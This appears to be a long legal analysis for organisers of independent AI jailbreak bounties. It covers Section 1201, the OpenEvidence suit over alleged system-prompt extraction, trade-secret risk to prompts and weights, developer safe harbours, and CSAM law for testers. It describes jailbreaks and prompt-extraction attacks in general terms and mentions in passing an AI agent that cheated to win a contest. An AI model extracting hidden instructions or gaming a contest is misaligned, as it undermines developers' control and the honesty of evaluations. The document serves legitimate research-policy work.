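The Copyright Office began its next review in June 2026. On 28 October it sorted the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) gives supporters until 7 December to file their evidence and opponents until 22 February 2027. Replies are due on 22 March. Any exemptions granted would run from October 2027 to October 2030.

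Gayed (2026) reported in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* that the Copyright Office plans to renew the security research exemption. His summary of the ten classes mentions captioning, smart televisions, video games and repair but not AI safety research, though it does not name every class. An organiser hoping for a new exemption would need to check the notice itself.

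Anyone who petitions for an exemption again will struggle to prove that Section 1201 is what stops them as long as the Copyright Office maintains that the section does not cover jailbreaks. In 2024, the Register noted that nobody had shown her a concrete threat. She also had "significant reservations" about the kind of exemption an independent bounty needs, one for testing on other people's servers, partly because heavy use of a model costs its owner money.

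### OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical

A few months after the refusal, an AI company brought a Section 1201 claim over prompts. OpenEvidence, based in Massachusetts, makes an AI system that answers doctors' questions. On 26 February 2025, it sued Pathway Medical, a Canadian competitor, and Pathway's co-founder Louis Mullie in the federal district court in Massachusetts. PacerMonitor (2025) lists Myong Joun as the judge.

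OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway impersonated a medical provider in Pensacola, Florida, to get past OpenEvidence's restrictions on who could use its platform, then tried dozens of times to extract confidential information with prompts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025). OpenEvidence said in its complaint that Mullie wanted its full system prompt, including the examples in it.

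ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *AI trade secret case* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence's main claim was trade-secret theft and its third was circumvention under Section 1201. OpenEvidence also sued for computer fraud and breach of contract. The circumvention claim would have been weak if the judge had followed the Register, who regarded neither jailbreak prompts nor the misuse of a valid login as circumvention. But the claim gives future petitioners a real example of the threat that the Register found missing from the 2024 record.

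In June 2025, Pathway asked the court to dismiss the case. According to an analysis on JD Supra, Pathway argued that OpenEvidence had not alleged access to any non-public information, and that sending prompts through a public interface was lawful reverse engineering (working out how a product was made by studying it). OpenEvidence filed an amended complaint in August.

The court does not appear to have ruled on these arguments. In August, Doximity, which OpenEvidence was already suing over similar allegations, announced that it was buying Pathway. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway case on 23 October "without prejudice", meaning that it could sue again, and said it would pursue the allegations in one of its other suits. Chambers' legal guide *Trade Secrets 2026* contrasts the case with other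 Massachusetts trade-secret suits that reached decisions on the merits that year.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) reported that OpenEvidence also settled with a third company, Veracity Health, which left the suit against Doximity. In November 2025, two of OpenEvidence's rivals accused it of using the courts to harass and defame competitors, according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al* (2025). The Doximity case may since have produced the ruling that the Pathway case did not, so a lawyer should check it before advising anyone who plans to pay for system prompts.

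Pathway sold a competing product, and OpenEvidence accused it of lying about who it was. A bounty participant who signs up in their own name and reports what they find should have a much more sympathetic case. An organiser can help by refusing any entry obtained through a false identity or someone else's login.

### What a developer has to prove in a trade-secret case

OpenEvidence sued under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. Most states have similar laws. Under the federal Act, information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because competitors don't know it and cannot readily work it out by proper means. The secret must also relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce, such as a commercial AI model.

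The developer then has to prove misappropriation. A person misappropriates a secret by acquiring it while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone obtained it by improper means. Disclosing or using the secret without consent is also misappropriation if the person got it improperly or had reason to know that their source did.

The Act's definition of improper means includes theft, bribery, misrepresentation, hacking and inducing someone to break a duty of secrecy, and expressly excludes reverse engineering and independent discovery. Under this definition, the alleged impersonation may have been a bigger problem for Pathway than the prompts.

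The law is unsettled on whether a prompt attack from an honestly obtained account is an improper way to acquire a trade secret. The participant would argue that asking a product questions is a way of studying it. The developer would respond that its terms forbid the attack, but courts disagree on whether breaking such a term makes reverse engineering improper.

Lawyers also doubted whether trade-secret law suits chatbots. Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025) described the difficulty of protecting proprietary information in AI systems. An article posted by the law firm Mayer Brown explains that a system built to respond to requests can give away its owner's secrets in its responses. A developer may have trouble showing that it took reasonable measures to protect its instructions if it put them in a public chatbot knowing that such products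 leak.

### Harmful outputs, hidden instructions and weights

A bounty that pays for harmful outputs carries little risk under anti-circumvention or trade-secret law. A model's explanation of how to make a poison, for example, is not the developer's trade secret. The jailbreak that produced it is not one either, because the participant discovered it independently. An answer could occasionally contain confidential material, such as another company's documents, so the rules should tell participants not to submit such material.

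System prompts are riskier, but their competitive value varies widely. One that tells a chatbot to be polite has almost none. OpenEvidence described its own as extremely valuable, and a long prompt that records months of work with doctors might well be. A developer cannot claim that a system prompt it has published is secret, and it will have trouble claiming this for one that has circulated online for a year.

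Weights are the clearest trade secret of the three. They can cost a developer hundreds of millions of dollars to produce, a competitor could use them immediately, and developers of closed models guard them closely. Mozilla's 0DIN nonetheless offers its top reward for extracting them. If a participant broke into a server or decrypted a file to get them, the developer could probably prove improper means easily. It might also sue under Section 1201, although the Copyright Office said in 2024 that it was unsettled whether copyright protects AI models.

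A participant might instead try to reconstruct part of a model from its answers. This looks more like reverse engineering, but the number of queries matters. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama held that a company that used a bot to copy millions of insurance quotes from a public website could have misappropriated the database behind them, even though anyone could look up a single quote. A developer would make the same argument about a participant who sent a model millions of queries.

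### Paying, holding and publishing

#### Paying

An organiser that buys a trade secret commits misappropriation itself if the participant used improper methods to get the secret and the organiser had reason to know it. The developer therefore does not need a theory of secondary liability, whereas it would need one for a breach of its terms. An organiser that advertised a reward for secret material would also find it hard to claim that it did not know how participants would get it.

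The largest risk probably comes from insiders. An employee who copied the weights to win a prize would break a duty of secrecy, and the prize could look like a bribe. The rules should exclude the developer's current and former staff and contractors, and the organiser should ask every winner how they obtained what they submitted.

Trade-secret theft can also be a federal crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison for an individual. The offence covers people who knowingly buy or receive stolen secrets, but a prosecutor must show that they intended to economically benefit someone other than the owner and knew or intended that the owner would be harmed. An organiser would have a strong defence if it planned to give everything back to the developer, but not if it planned to sell it to subscribers.

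#### Holding submissions

An organiser acquires a trade secret by receiving it, even if it never pays for the submission. Participants may also send secrets that nobody asked for. The organiser can reduce this risk through rules that require a short description first, as 0DIN does, and forbid participants from uploading a full set of weights.

If the organiser kept the material and someone stole it, the developer would blame the organiser for the leak. In extraordinary circumstances, the Act also lets a judge order the seizure of property without warning its holder, to stop a secret from spreading. A small organisation that kept the material could lose the computers that contain all its other submissions.

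Deleting a secret promptly is usually sensible, but once the developer has threatened to sue, the organiser generally has to preserve evidence. Deleting the secret then could lead a court to infer that it would have hurt the organiser's case. The organiser should instead cut off access to the file and let a lawyer arrange its return.

#### Publishing findings

Publication usually does the most damage, because a secret loses its value once competitors can read it. The developer could claim its losses, and a court can add up to twice that amount if the misappropriation was wilful and malicious. The developer could also seek an order to stop the organiser from publishing.

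Free-speech arguments would help the organiser only partly. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court protected a radio host who had broadcast an illegally recorded phone call about a public issue. But the host had played no part in the recording, whereas an organiser that offered a prize would have encouraged the attack. The Court also left open how its reasoning would apply to trade secrets. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2003), California's Supreme Court held that a court could order a man to remove a DVD decryption program from his website if it contained a trade secret. A lower court lifted the order the next year because the program had spread too widely to be secret.

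Publishing a working tool can also violate Section 1201. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the federal appeals court in New York upheld an order that stopped a hacker magazine from posting the same DVD program or linking to it. Posting the text of a jailbreak is much safer if the Register was right that jailbreaks don't circumvent anything. But a court that shared NTIA's view might treat a published prompt for extracting hidden instructions as a tool for circumvention.

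An organiser can avoid most of this by reporting that a model revealed its instructions, describing what they show about its safety, and sending the full text only to the developer. If the exact wording is itself of public interest, for example because the instructions tell a model to mislead its users, a lawyer should review the passage before the organiser publishes it.

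## Safe harbours: what developers promise and whom the promise covers

Most of the claims described so far belong to the developer, which can promise in advance not to bring them. In March 2024, Longpre and 22 colleagues, including Reid Southen, an artist banned from Midjourney, asked AI companies to promise this to anyone doing good-faith research on their models. The promises developers publish today mostly leave out jailbreaks. A participant who shows a finding to an outside organiser before the developer has agreed would probably lose any protection they had.

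### The 2024 proposal

The proposal has a legal part and a technical part. In the legal part, the developer waives its claims under its terms of service, the CFAA and Section 1201 against researchers who follow its disclosure rules. It also agrees to make it known that they acted in good faith if someone else sues them.

None of these promises mentions trade secrets. The developer also makes a general promise not to sue researchers who have followed the rules, which would cover a trade-secret claim. But the rules forbid intentionally accessing confidential data that belongs to others, so a participant who set out to extract a system prompt might not be covered.

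The proposal by Longpre and colleagues widens the Justice Department's definition of good-faith security research to cover research on any unwanted behaviour that a usage policy forbids, so research on jailbreaks or biased answers would qualify.

The technical part covers account suspensions, because a promise not to sue does not help a researcher who has lost their account. The developer would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, and would reinstate any it had wrongly suspended. It would also promise not to restrict research just because the results might hurt the company.

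Longpre and colleagues suggested two ways to tell researchers from criminals. A developer could let universities, non-profits or government bodies vet people before they start. Each organisation would receive access keys, choose its researchers and answer for any misuse under those keys. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers studying Meta's data. A developer unwilling to share control could instead offer a transparent appeal after a suspension, ideally with independent reviewers.

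An organiser could apply to be one of these partners. It would then have the developer's consent to run its bounty, which would remove most of the problems in this field, but it would also take responsibility for what strangers did with its keys.

In return for both kinds of protection, researchers would accept several duties:

- test only the systems in scope
- report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days
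- avoid disrupting the service or harming other users
- stop testing if they come across someone else's data, report it and delete their copies

### Would criminals hide behind the promise?

Longpre and colleagues argue that someone caught asking a model for a nerve agent recipe would not be protected just by claiming to be a researcher. The promise covers only people who followed the rules, and a court can examine afterwards whether they did. A person who never reported anything, or who used the recipe, would have no defence. The argument comes from a 2022 proposal to protect researchers who study social media, according to which a safe harbour of this kind would not increase misuse.

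This is a good answer as far as lawsuits are concerned. A developer gives up very little by promising not to sue people who report flaws to it, and the threat of a suit for breach of contract probably wouldn't deter a criminal who uses a false name.

That answer is weaker for account bans. If a developer leaves an account open because its owner might be a researcher, and the owner turns out to be building a weapon, a court's later finding of bad faith comes too late. Longpre and colleagues accept that developers will find it hard to tell researchers from malicious users without spending a lot of time or money, so they propose vetting or appeals instead of a blanket exemption from bans. For the most dangerous subjects, vetting people beforehand seems clearly better than reviewing suspensions afterwards.

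An open bounty makes this problem worse because anyone can claim they were planning to enter. An organiser can make false claims harder by registering participants before they test and setting a short deadline for reports. A participant with a dated registration and a prompt report would have much better evidence of good faith than someone who first mentioned the bounty after losing their account.

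### What seven developers offered in 2024

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Some of these companies have since changed their policies, so the comparison is mainly useful as a baseline.

The safe harbours Longpre and colleagues found were mostly for traditional security research, such as finding a way into someone else's account. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher was acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues considered this discretion the most important thing to change, because a company embarrassed by a finding could decide that the researcher had acted in bad faith.

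Researchers also had little recourse against suspensions. Only Google and Inflection gave users any reason when enforcing their policies, and the survey found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney banned suspended users' credit cards and email addresses and gave no refunds, so a determined tester could quickly lose hundreds of dollars.

OpenAI responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues welcomed the change but thought it was still unclear which activities OpenAI meant to protect.

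### A shared reporting system

In 2025, a larger group of 34 authors returned to the problem in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Longpre and Appel summarise the paper's proposals in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. The group drafted legal language that developers could adopt and a standard form for reporting flaws. It also wanted developers to run their own "flaw bounties" covering safety as well as security.

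Under this version of the safe harbour, the developer should commit to taking no legal action unless there is evidence that a researcher broke its rules. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which would help a participant who had behaved well but kept poor records.

The 2025 paper also proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would receive reports and pass them to every affected company. A flaw in one model often exists in others, so a researcher who tells only one developer leaves the rest exposed. The centre would set the publication date for sensitive flaws.

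An independent organiser already does some of the proposed centre's work when it passes findings to developers. But the centre would be neutral, and developers would have agreed to use it. They may not treat an organiser the same way if it pays for findings, sells them or competes for attention.

### HackerOne's standard text

On 20 January 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that its customers can adopt. HackerOne's older *Gold Standard Safe Harbor Statement* covers only research into security flaws. HackerOne's Ilona Cohen sees a similar gap in the Justice Department's policy, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

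HackerOne's new *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* covers testing for any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", which easily includes jailbreaks and the sort of cheating agent that won Palisade's contest. A company that adopts it treats the research as authorised and exempts it from conflicting terms "on a limited basis". The company promises not to sue or report the researcher, including for bypassing technical protections. If someone else sues the researcher, the company will say on request that the research was done in good faith.

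The promise applies only to AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls, and only to research that someone reports to that company while its programme is active. If Mozilla adopted it, a participant attacking Claude for 0DIN would gain no promise from Anthropic. Even if Anthropic adopted it, a participant who reported only to the organiser would not meet the reporting condition. The organiser could fix this by forwarding every valid report to the developer in the participant's name, since the text does not specify who must send the report.

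Companies have to opt in to the AI text, whereas the Gold Standard is switched on by default for new programmes, according to HackerOne's guidance for customers. Adopting the AI text adds a badge to the programme's page but doesn't change the list of systems in scope, so participants should check that list as well as the badge.

A search found no list of adopters of the AI safe harbour and no major AI developer that had confirmed adopting it. Anthropic runs its public bounty on HackerOne, but the AI safe harbour field in the programme's May 2026 record is blank, which suggests but does not prove that Anthropic had not adopted it. CyberScoop asked OpenAI and Anthropic for comment, and neither had replied when it published its article.

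### What the large developers promise now

#### OpenAI

In a July 2024 copy of its bug bounty rules, OpenAI took the unusual approach of refusing to pay for jailbreaks while promising safe harbour for "model issues research" that followed its policy. A participant who reported a jailbreak through the right form at the time would have had a decent argument that OpenAI had agreed not to sue. The rules also took precedence over any conflicting OpenAI agreement, which would have helped the participant against the terms of service's ban on bypassing safeguards.

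OpenAI's safety bounty, opened in March 2026, has a different scope. OpenAI will pay for reports of ways to evade an account ban or get around its controls on automation, either of which could otherwise lead to a user losing their account. It will also consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a discrete fix. Jailbreaks remain outside the public programme, and the announcement does not mention a safe harbour. A participant would need to look for one in the programme's detailed rules, and should check whether those rules still contain the 2024 sentence about model issues.

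#### Anthropic

Anthropic's public bounty covers its infrastructure and code. It excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, although the company invites people who encounter them to email the details. Anthropic's separate *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, also excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" but welcomes reports of jailbreaks.

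A participant would have a weak argument that a company agrees to jailbreak testing by asking people to email it the jailbreaks they find. Anthropic invites reports from people who come across a jailbreak, but its usage policy forbids them to look for one without prior authorisation. The invitation would make it awkward for Anthropic to sue someone who had quietly emailed a finding, but it would be much less useful to someone hunting for jailbreaks to win another organisation's prize.

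Anthropic authorises some people to look for jailbreaks through its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed information about biological threats. Applicants whom Anthropic accepts get free access to a special version of the model, which they may use only for authorised red-teaming. This separate access also lets Anthropic tell testers from criminals, and no independent organiser can provide it.

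#### Google and Meta

Google launched a dedicated reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025, with prizes of up to $20,000. The programme excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections (hidden or planted instructions that hijack a model) and alignment problems, though Google still encourages people to report them, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google had earlier planned grants for chosen researchers to study jailbreaks, according to its *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. A participant in an independent bounty is unlikely to have such a grant, and would need to check that any legal promise in Google's reward rules covers findings Google does not pay for before relying on it.

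In 2024, Longpre and colleagues wrote that Meta's safe harbour covered only security research and applied at Meta's sole discretion. They added that Meta could revoke a researcher's right to use Llama 2, even though its weights were free to download.

The published texts differ on the points that matter most to someone entering an independent bounty:

| Text | Does it cover jailbreaks? | When may the tester tell an organiser? | Who judges good faith? |
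| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model promise by Longpre and colleagues, 2024 | Yes | After an agreed period, usually 90 days | Not the developer alone |
| HackerOne's AI text, 2026 | Yes, on the adopter's own systems | No rule, but the adopter must get a report | Both sides, under HackerOne's guidance |
| OpenAI's bounty rules, 2024 copy | Yes, without a reward | Once OpenAI authorises release | The rules of engagement set the standard |
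| Anthropic's public bounty, 2026 | No | Once Anthropic confirms in writing | Anthropic |

### Telling the organiser first

Even if a developer extended its promise to jailbreaks, most independent bounties would have trouble complying with its confidentiality rules. A participant in Anthropic's public bounty may not tell a third party that a flaw exists until Anthropic gives written permission. Sending the flaw to a judge at another organisation breaks that rule, even if the judge keeps it confidential. OpenAI's 2024 rules required confidentiality until its security team authorised release, which it aimed to do within 90 days of receiving a report.

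Developers' safe harbour rules can also conflict with a bounty organiser's. Mozilla requires a 0DIN finder to keep a full report confidential for up to two weeks while it checks the finding. A finder who wanted a developer's protection would need to tell the developer promptly and Mozilla later, but Mozilla wants to be told first. The finder would have to choose between Mozilla's reward and the developer's promise not to sue.

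An organiser could instead have participants report to the developer first, wait until it permitted disclosure, and only then submit the finding with proof of the date they reported it. The organiser could award priority by that date, so nobody would lose a prize because the developer was slow. This would work for a standing bounty but not for a one-month contest, and a developer that never replied could block the prize. The rules would therefore need a deadline after which participants could choose to submit anyway, with a warning that they might then lose the developer's protection.

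**Payment.** Anthropic will not protect anyone who demands payment as a condition of disclosing a flaw. HackerOne gives "withholding findings unless payment is provided" as an example of conduct that may not be in good faith. Both clauses seem aimed at extortion of the developer, and neither forbids a prize from someone else. But HackerOne's clause does not specify who would be paying, so read literally it could cover a 0DIN finder who sends Mozilla an abstract and withholds the details until they know the price.

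A participant can mostly avoid this problem by giving the developer the full details for free and without conditions, whether or not the organiser pays. They should also avoid mentioning the prize in a way that sounds like bargaining. A security team that has never heard of the contest could easily read "I am entering this in a contest on Friday" as a threat.

**Private programmes.** Participants in a developer's private bounty are under much stricter terms. In Anthropic's jailbreak programme, they sign an NDA and may not disclose a jailbreak outside the programme without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. They also may not reveal the test questions or details of the classifiers. In 2025, the NDA for OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

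An organiser that bought one of these findings would risk inducing a breach of the NDA and, because the NDA creates a duty of secrecy, acquiring a trade secret by improper means. The organiser should ask each winner whether they have ever joined a private programme for the same model. It should reject anything the winner learned there, even if the winner offers to repeat the attack from an ordinary account.

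**Publication.** Anthropic writes in its disclosure policy that it fully supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. The request is reasonable, but the policy sets no deadline for Anthropic's approval. A researcher who published without it could lose the policy's protection, even after waiting a year. The 90-day period that Longpre and colleagues had in mind would give researchers a date to plan around.

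### Who decides what good faith means

A legal promise protects a researcher much less if the company that made it can decide afterwards that the researcher did not qualify. Anthropic promises not to pursue researchers who "in our sole determination" made a good-faith effort to follow its policy, and says it will generally presume good faith if they keep to its guidelines. That presumption helps, but one of the guidelines requires researchers to test for the "sole purpose" of finding vulnerabilities and reporting them to Anthropic, and a participant who is also trying to win an independent prize has a second purpose.

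A court would probably not let Anthropic use its discretion dishonestly. Courts in many American states, including California, read a duty of good faith and fair dealing into contracts, and a researcher could argue that Anthropic had no honest basis for its decision. But they would be making that argument after Anthropic had sued them, and the safe harbour is supposed to prevent such a lawsuit.

HackerOne advises its customers not to decide the question alone. The two sides should try to agree, and look to common best practice if they can't. The company should also not withdraw protection retroactively without clear evidence of bad faith. These principles are in HackerOne's guidance but not in the AI promise itself, so a researcher would have to persuade a court to read them into the promise.

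Anthropic's older disclosure programme, which it closed to new reports in May 2026, shows why a badge is not enough. HackerOne listed the programme as covered by the Gold Standard, but Anthropic's own text on the same page gave Anthropic sole discretion to judge good faith. If the two had conflicted, the parties would have had to argue over which governed.

When Anthropic changes its bounty policy, the old version still applies to flaws that researchers disclosed before the change. If an organiser spends three weeks validating a finding before anyone tells Anthropic, and the policy changes in that time, the participant could face harsher rules than those they read when they ran the test. Participants should save a dated copy of the policy in any case.

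### Whether the organiser gets any protection

The texts all protect the tester. HackerOne defines good-faith AI research as "accessing or using an AI system" for testing, which does not describe an organiser that writes rules and sends money. Longpre and colleagues used broader wording, protecting "anyone conducting good faith research". An organiser like Palisade, which ran the agents and wrote up the results, could reasonably say it was conducting research. A foundation that only paid the prizes would have a harder time saying so.

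An organiser may still benefit indirectly from a promise made to participants. In California, a claim for inducing a breach of contract requires an actual breach. If the developer has waived the term that forbids jailbreaking, a participant who jailbreaks the model under that waiver has not breached the contract, so the organiser has not induced a breach. The same reasoning applies to a claim that the organiser helped someone gain unauthorised access, because the developer has authorised the access.

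This is probably the best legal argument that a safe harbour gives an organiser, but it fails if the participant breaks the conditions. An organiser that tells participants to send it their findings first may cause them to break the confidentiality rule, lose the waiver and become liable for the original jailbreak. The organiser would then have caused the breach that the developer accuses it of inducing. The argument is also no defence to claims against the organiser for its own acts, such as receiving a trade secret or breaking the terms itself.

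Before launching, an organiser could ask the developer for two additions to an existing policy. One would extend the promise to people who organise, fund, judge or reproduce the research. The other would let participants share findings with a named group of judges under the same duty of confidence. A developer might agree to these additions more readily than to endorsing the whole bounty, because it would not have to fund prizes or approve the results. If the developer refuses, the organiser will know that it has no permission, but the developer will also find it easier to show that the organiser knew this.

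### Proposals for legislation and the EU code

Legislators could protect people whom developers do not want to protect. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (June 2024) wrote that Congress encourages companies to protect security researchers but does not yet do the same for AI safety research, a gap they wanted to close. Longpre and colleagues had also recommended that governments consider safe harbours against criminal charges, which a developer's promise cannot provide. They thought guaranteeing these safe harbours might require a statute, though prosecutors could offer some protection by publishing a policy.

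A statute could also protect an organiser more than any of the voluntary texts. Congress could define protected research to include funding and coordinating it, stop developers from enforcing contract terms against it, and let the courts decide whether it was done in good faith. Congress would also have to decide how to treat participants who test the most dangerous capabilities, because developers have the strongest reasons to insist on vetting them. Anyone planning a bounty should have a lawyer check for current federal and state bills, because AI legislation is changing quickly.

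The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, already contains a safe harbour clause. The code is voluntary, and developers can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter agree to give independent external evaluators free access to their most capable models after release. They also agree not to retaliate against those evaluators for testing the models or publishing what they find, whether through legal action or technical measures such as account bans.

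Evaluators must meet conditions similar to those Longpre and colleagues proposed. They must not deliberately disrupt the model, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as threats. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, but the developer generally may not delay publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings. This is much better for researchers than waiting for written permission with no deadline.

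An independent bounty would probably not qualify. The clause is part of a system in which developers publish criteria and select evaluators who apply, and contest entrants from the public have not gone through that selection. An organiser with real expertise could apply to be an evaluator and test the participants' ideas with its own access, if the developer's conditions allowed that. It should also ask a European lawyer whether an evaluator could enforce the clause in court, since the code is a commitment to regulators and not a contract with researchers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused.

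### What an organiser can promise on its own

An organiser can publish its own safe harbour, but it can waive only its own claims, so the developer can still sue participants. HackerOne's AI safe harbour text includes a warning that the company adopting it cannot authorise research on other companies' systems. An organiser whose whole contest takes place on another company's system needs that warning at the top of its rules, and would do better not to use "safe harbour" as a heading. A participant who relied on the phrase and lost money could accuse the organiser of misleading them.

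Some narrower promises would still be worth having. GitHub, the code-hosting company, offers a good model. When a report affects another company's service, GitHub limits what it shares with that company about the researcher. An organiser could go further and withhold the full report until the developer agrees in writing not to take legal action over it. If the developer refuses and the flaw is dangerous, the organiser should still warn the developer, but leave out the participant's name.

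Anonymity of this kind has limits, because a court can order the organiser to identify participants. The organiser can promise that, where the law allows, it will tell participants about such an order in time for them to contest it. It can also collect less information. It needs enough to pay winners and check them against sanctions lists, but it rarely needs a passport from anyone who did not win.

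The organiser can also promise to support participants with evidence. If a developer accuses a participant of bad faith, the organiser could confirm when they registered, which rules they agreed to and when they reported the flaw. This takes very little effort and could decide whether a court believes the participant. The organiser should keep those records for several years, since a developer may not sue at once.

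Money is the most valuable thing an organiser can offer. It could set aside a fixed sum for participants' legal advice, or agree to pay defence costs up to a stated limit for anyone who followed the rules. The organiser can make the offer conditional on participants obeying the developer's terms and stopping when the developer tells them to, to keep the developer from citing it as encouragement to break contracts. In a jailbreak bounty, however, that condition would exclude nearly everyone who needed the help. A lawyer should draft the offer, and the organiser should publish the limit, because participants who believe their cover is unlimited may take risks that a few thousand dollars will not pay for.

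## Test outputs that are illegal to produce

A developer's promise not to sue does not make it legal to produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning sexual images of children. CSAM laws exist to protect children, not server owners, so prosecutors do not have to prove a lack of permission as they do in computer misuse cases. A participant who gets an image generator to produce such an image could commit a serious crime even if the developer had invited the test in writing. In the United States, the developer's own staff face the same risk.

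These failures are worth finding. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, identified 3,443 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet. But a bounty is a bad way to look for such failures, because it offers strangers money for the files and then sends the files to a second group of people.

### What American federal law forbids

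Federal prosecutors can use two sets of laws. The first, the main CSAM statutes, bans images of real children even if the images are not obscene, and it includes innocent photographs of an identifiable child that someone has altered. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the government could not extend this ban to images made without any real child.

Congress responded in 2003 with section 1466A of the federal criminal code, which covers obscene images of children even if the child does not exist. It applies to anyone who knowingly produces, distributes, receives or possesses such an image, and a first offence of producing or distributing one carries five to twenty years in prison. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, predicted in Tech Policy Press' *Court Rules That Constitution Protects Private Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* that prosecutors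 would rely on this section more as AI images became realistic.

A jury decides whether an image is obscene, partly by applying its own community's standards and partly by asking whether the work lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. A participant could argue that a test result has scientific value, but the jury would be looking at the image itself, so it would be unwise to plan a test that relies on that argument.

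The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, limited the law in one respect on 25 August 2026, when it upheld the dismissal of a charge of possessing AI-generated sexual images of children. In *United States v. Steven Anderegg*, the government accused a software engineer of using Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to make hundreds of these images and of sending some to a minor. The government conceded that the images did not depict a real child. A federal district judge in Wisconsin dismissed the possession charge, and the Seventh Circuit agreed, following *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court held that people may keep obscene material in their own homes.

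This ruling gives a bounty very little protection. Anderegg still faces the charges of producing, distributing and transferring the images, and a participant who wins a prize will normally have produced an image and sent it to someone. An organiser that stores submissions in an office or on a rented server is not possessing them in a private home. If the output resembles an identifiable child, the main CSAM statutes apply, and the Supreme Court lets governments enforce those even inside the home.

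Other courts may also see the question differently. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025), the Eighth Circuit upheld a conviction under section 1466A over anime images, because obscenity has no First Amendment protection whether the children depicted are real or fictional. In March 2026, Seaton asked the Supreme Court to review the case. Two of the three *Anderegg* judges and Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, have also asked the Court for guidance.

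### The missing exemption for testers

No federal law protects people who test whether a model will produce CSAM. The Justice Department's policy on good-faith security research covers only charges under the CFAA, not CSAM charges. In *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025), Pfefferkorn says that testers work "with one hand tied behind their backs" while criminals do not. Thorn, a non-profit that builds tools against child abuse, told Mithani that it would do more of this testing if it knew which parts were legally risky. Pfefferkorn and her colleagues also found that legal risk was holding back AI companies, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*.

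Pfefferkorn would prefer Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour. The Justice Department could instead publish a letter promising not to prosecute, or the president could issue an executive order, but a later administration could withdraw either. To keep offenders from posing as testers, she suggested protecting only people who work for a particular company or have a contract with it. This precaution is sensible, but it would exclude everyone in an independent bounty.

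Arkansas has already passed an exemption with a similar limit. The Arkansas General Assembly's *House Bill 1877* (2025) exempts online services whose good-faith "adversarial testing" generates these images, but it requires the testing to be done in a controlled environment and "in collaboration with an artificial intelligence developer". An organiser acting without the developer's consent cannot meet that definition, and a tester who does meet it could still face federal charges.

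The federal bills closest to the subject would not help either. The PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act, introduced in July 2025, would give companies some immunity from civil claims if they screened their training data for CSAM under a voluntary framework, according to congress.wiki's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025*. The bill does not deal with testing what a model produces. The Safe Cloud Storage Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026, would protect cloud companies that store CSAM under contract for law enforcement, according to BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act*. OpenAI has asked state legislatures for a good-faith safe harbour in its *Child Protection Blueprint*.

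### Britain's authorisation for testers

In the UK, it is illegal to create, possess or distribute child sexual abuse images, whether or not a real child appears in them. On 12 November 2025 the government announced that it would let "authorised testers" check models for this material. The testers it had in mind were technology companies and child safety charities, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*.

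Parliament put the idea into section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The section lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give a defence to testers the minister has authorised. The testing can include checking whether a technology can be used to create prohibited material, so it can cover ordinary commercial models as well as those built for abuse. The defence can also cover extreme pornography and intimate images of adults.

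Section 111 came into force on 29 June 2026, but it only lets the minister make regulations. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) reports that the defence was not yet operational in November. Anyone who generates these images in Britain believing that the government has "legalised testing" is therefore making a serious mistake.

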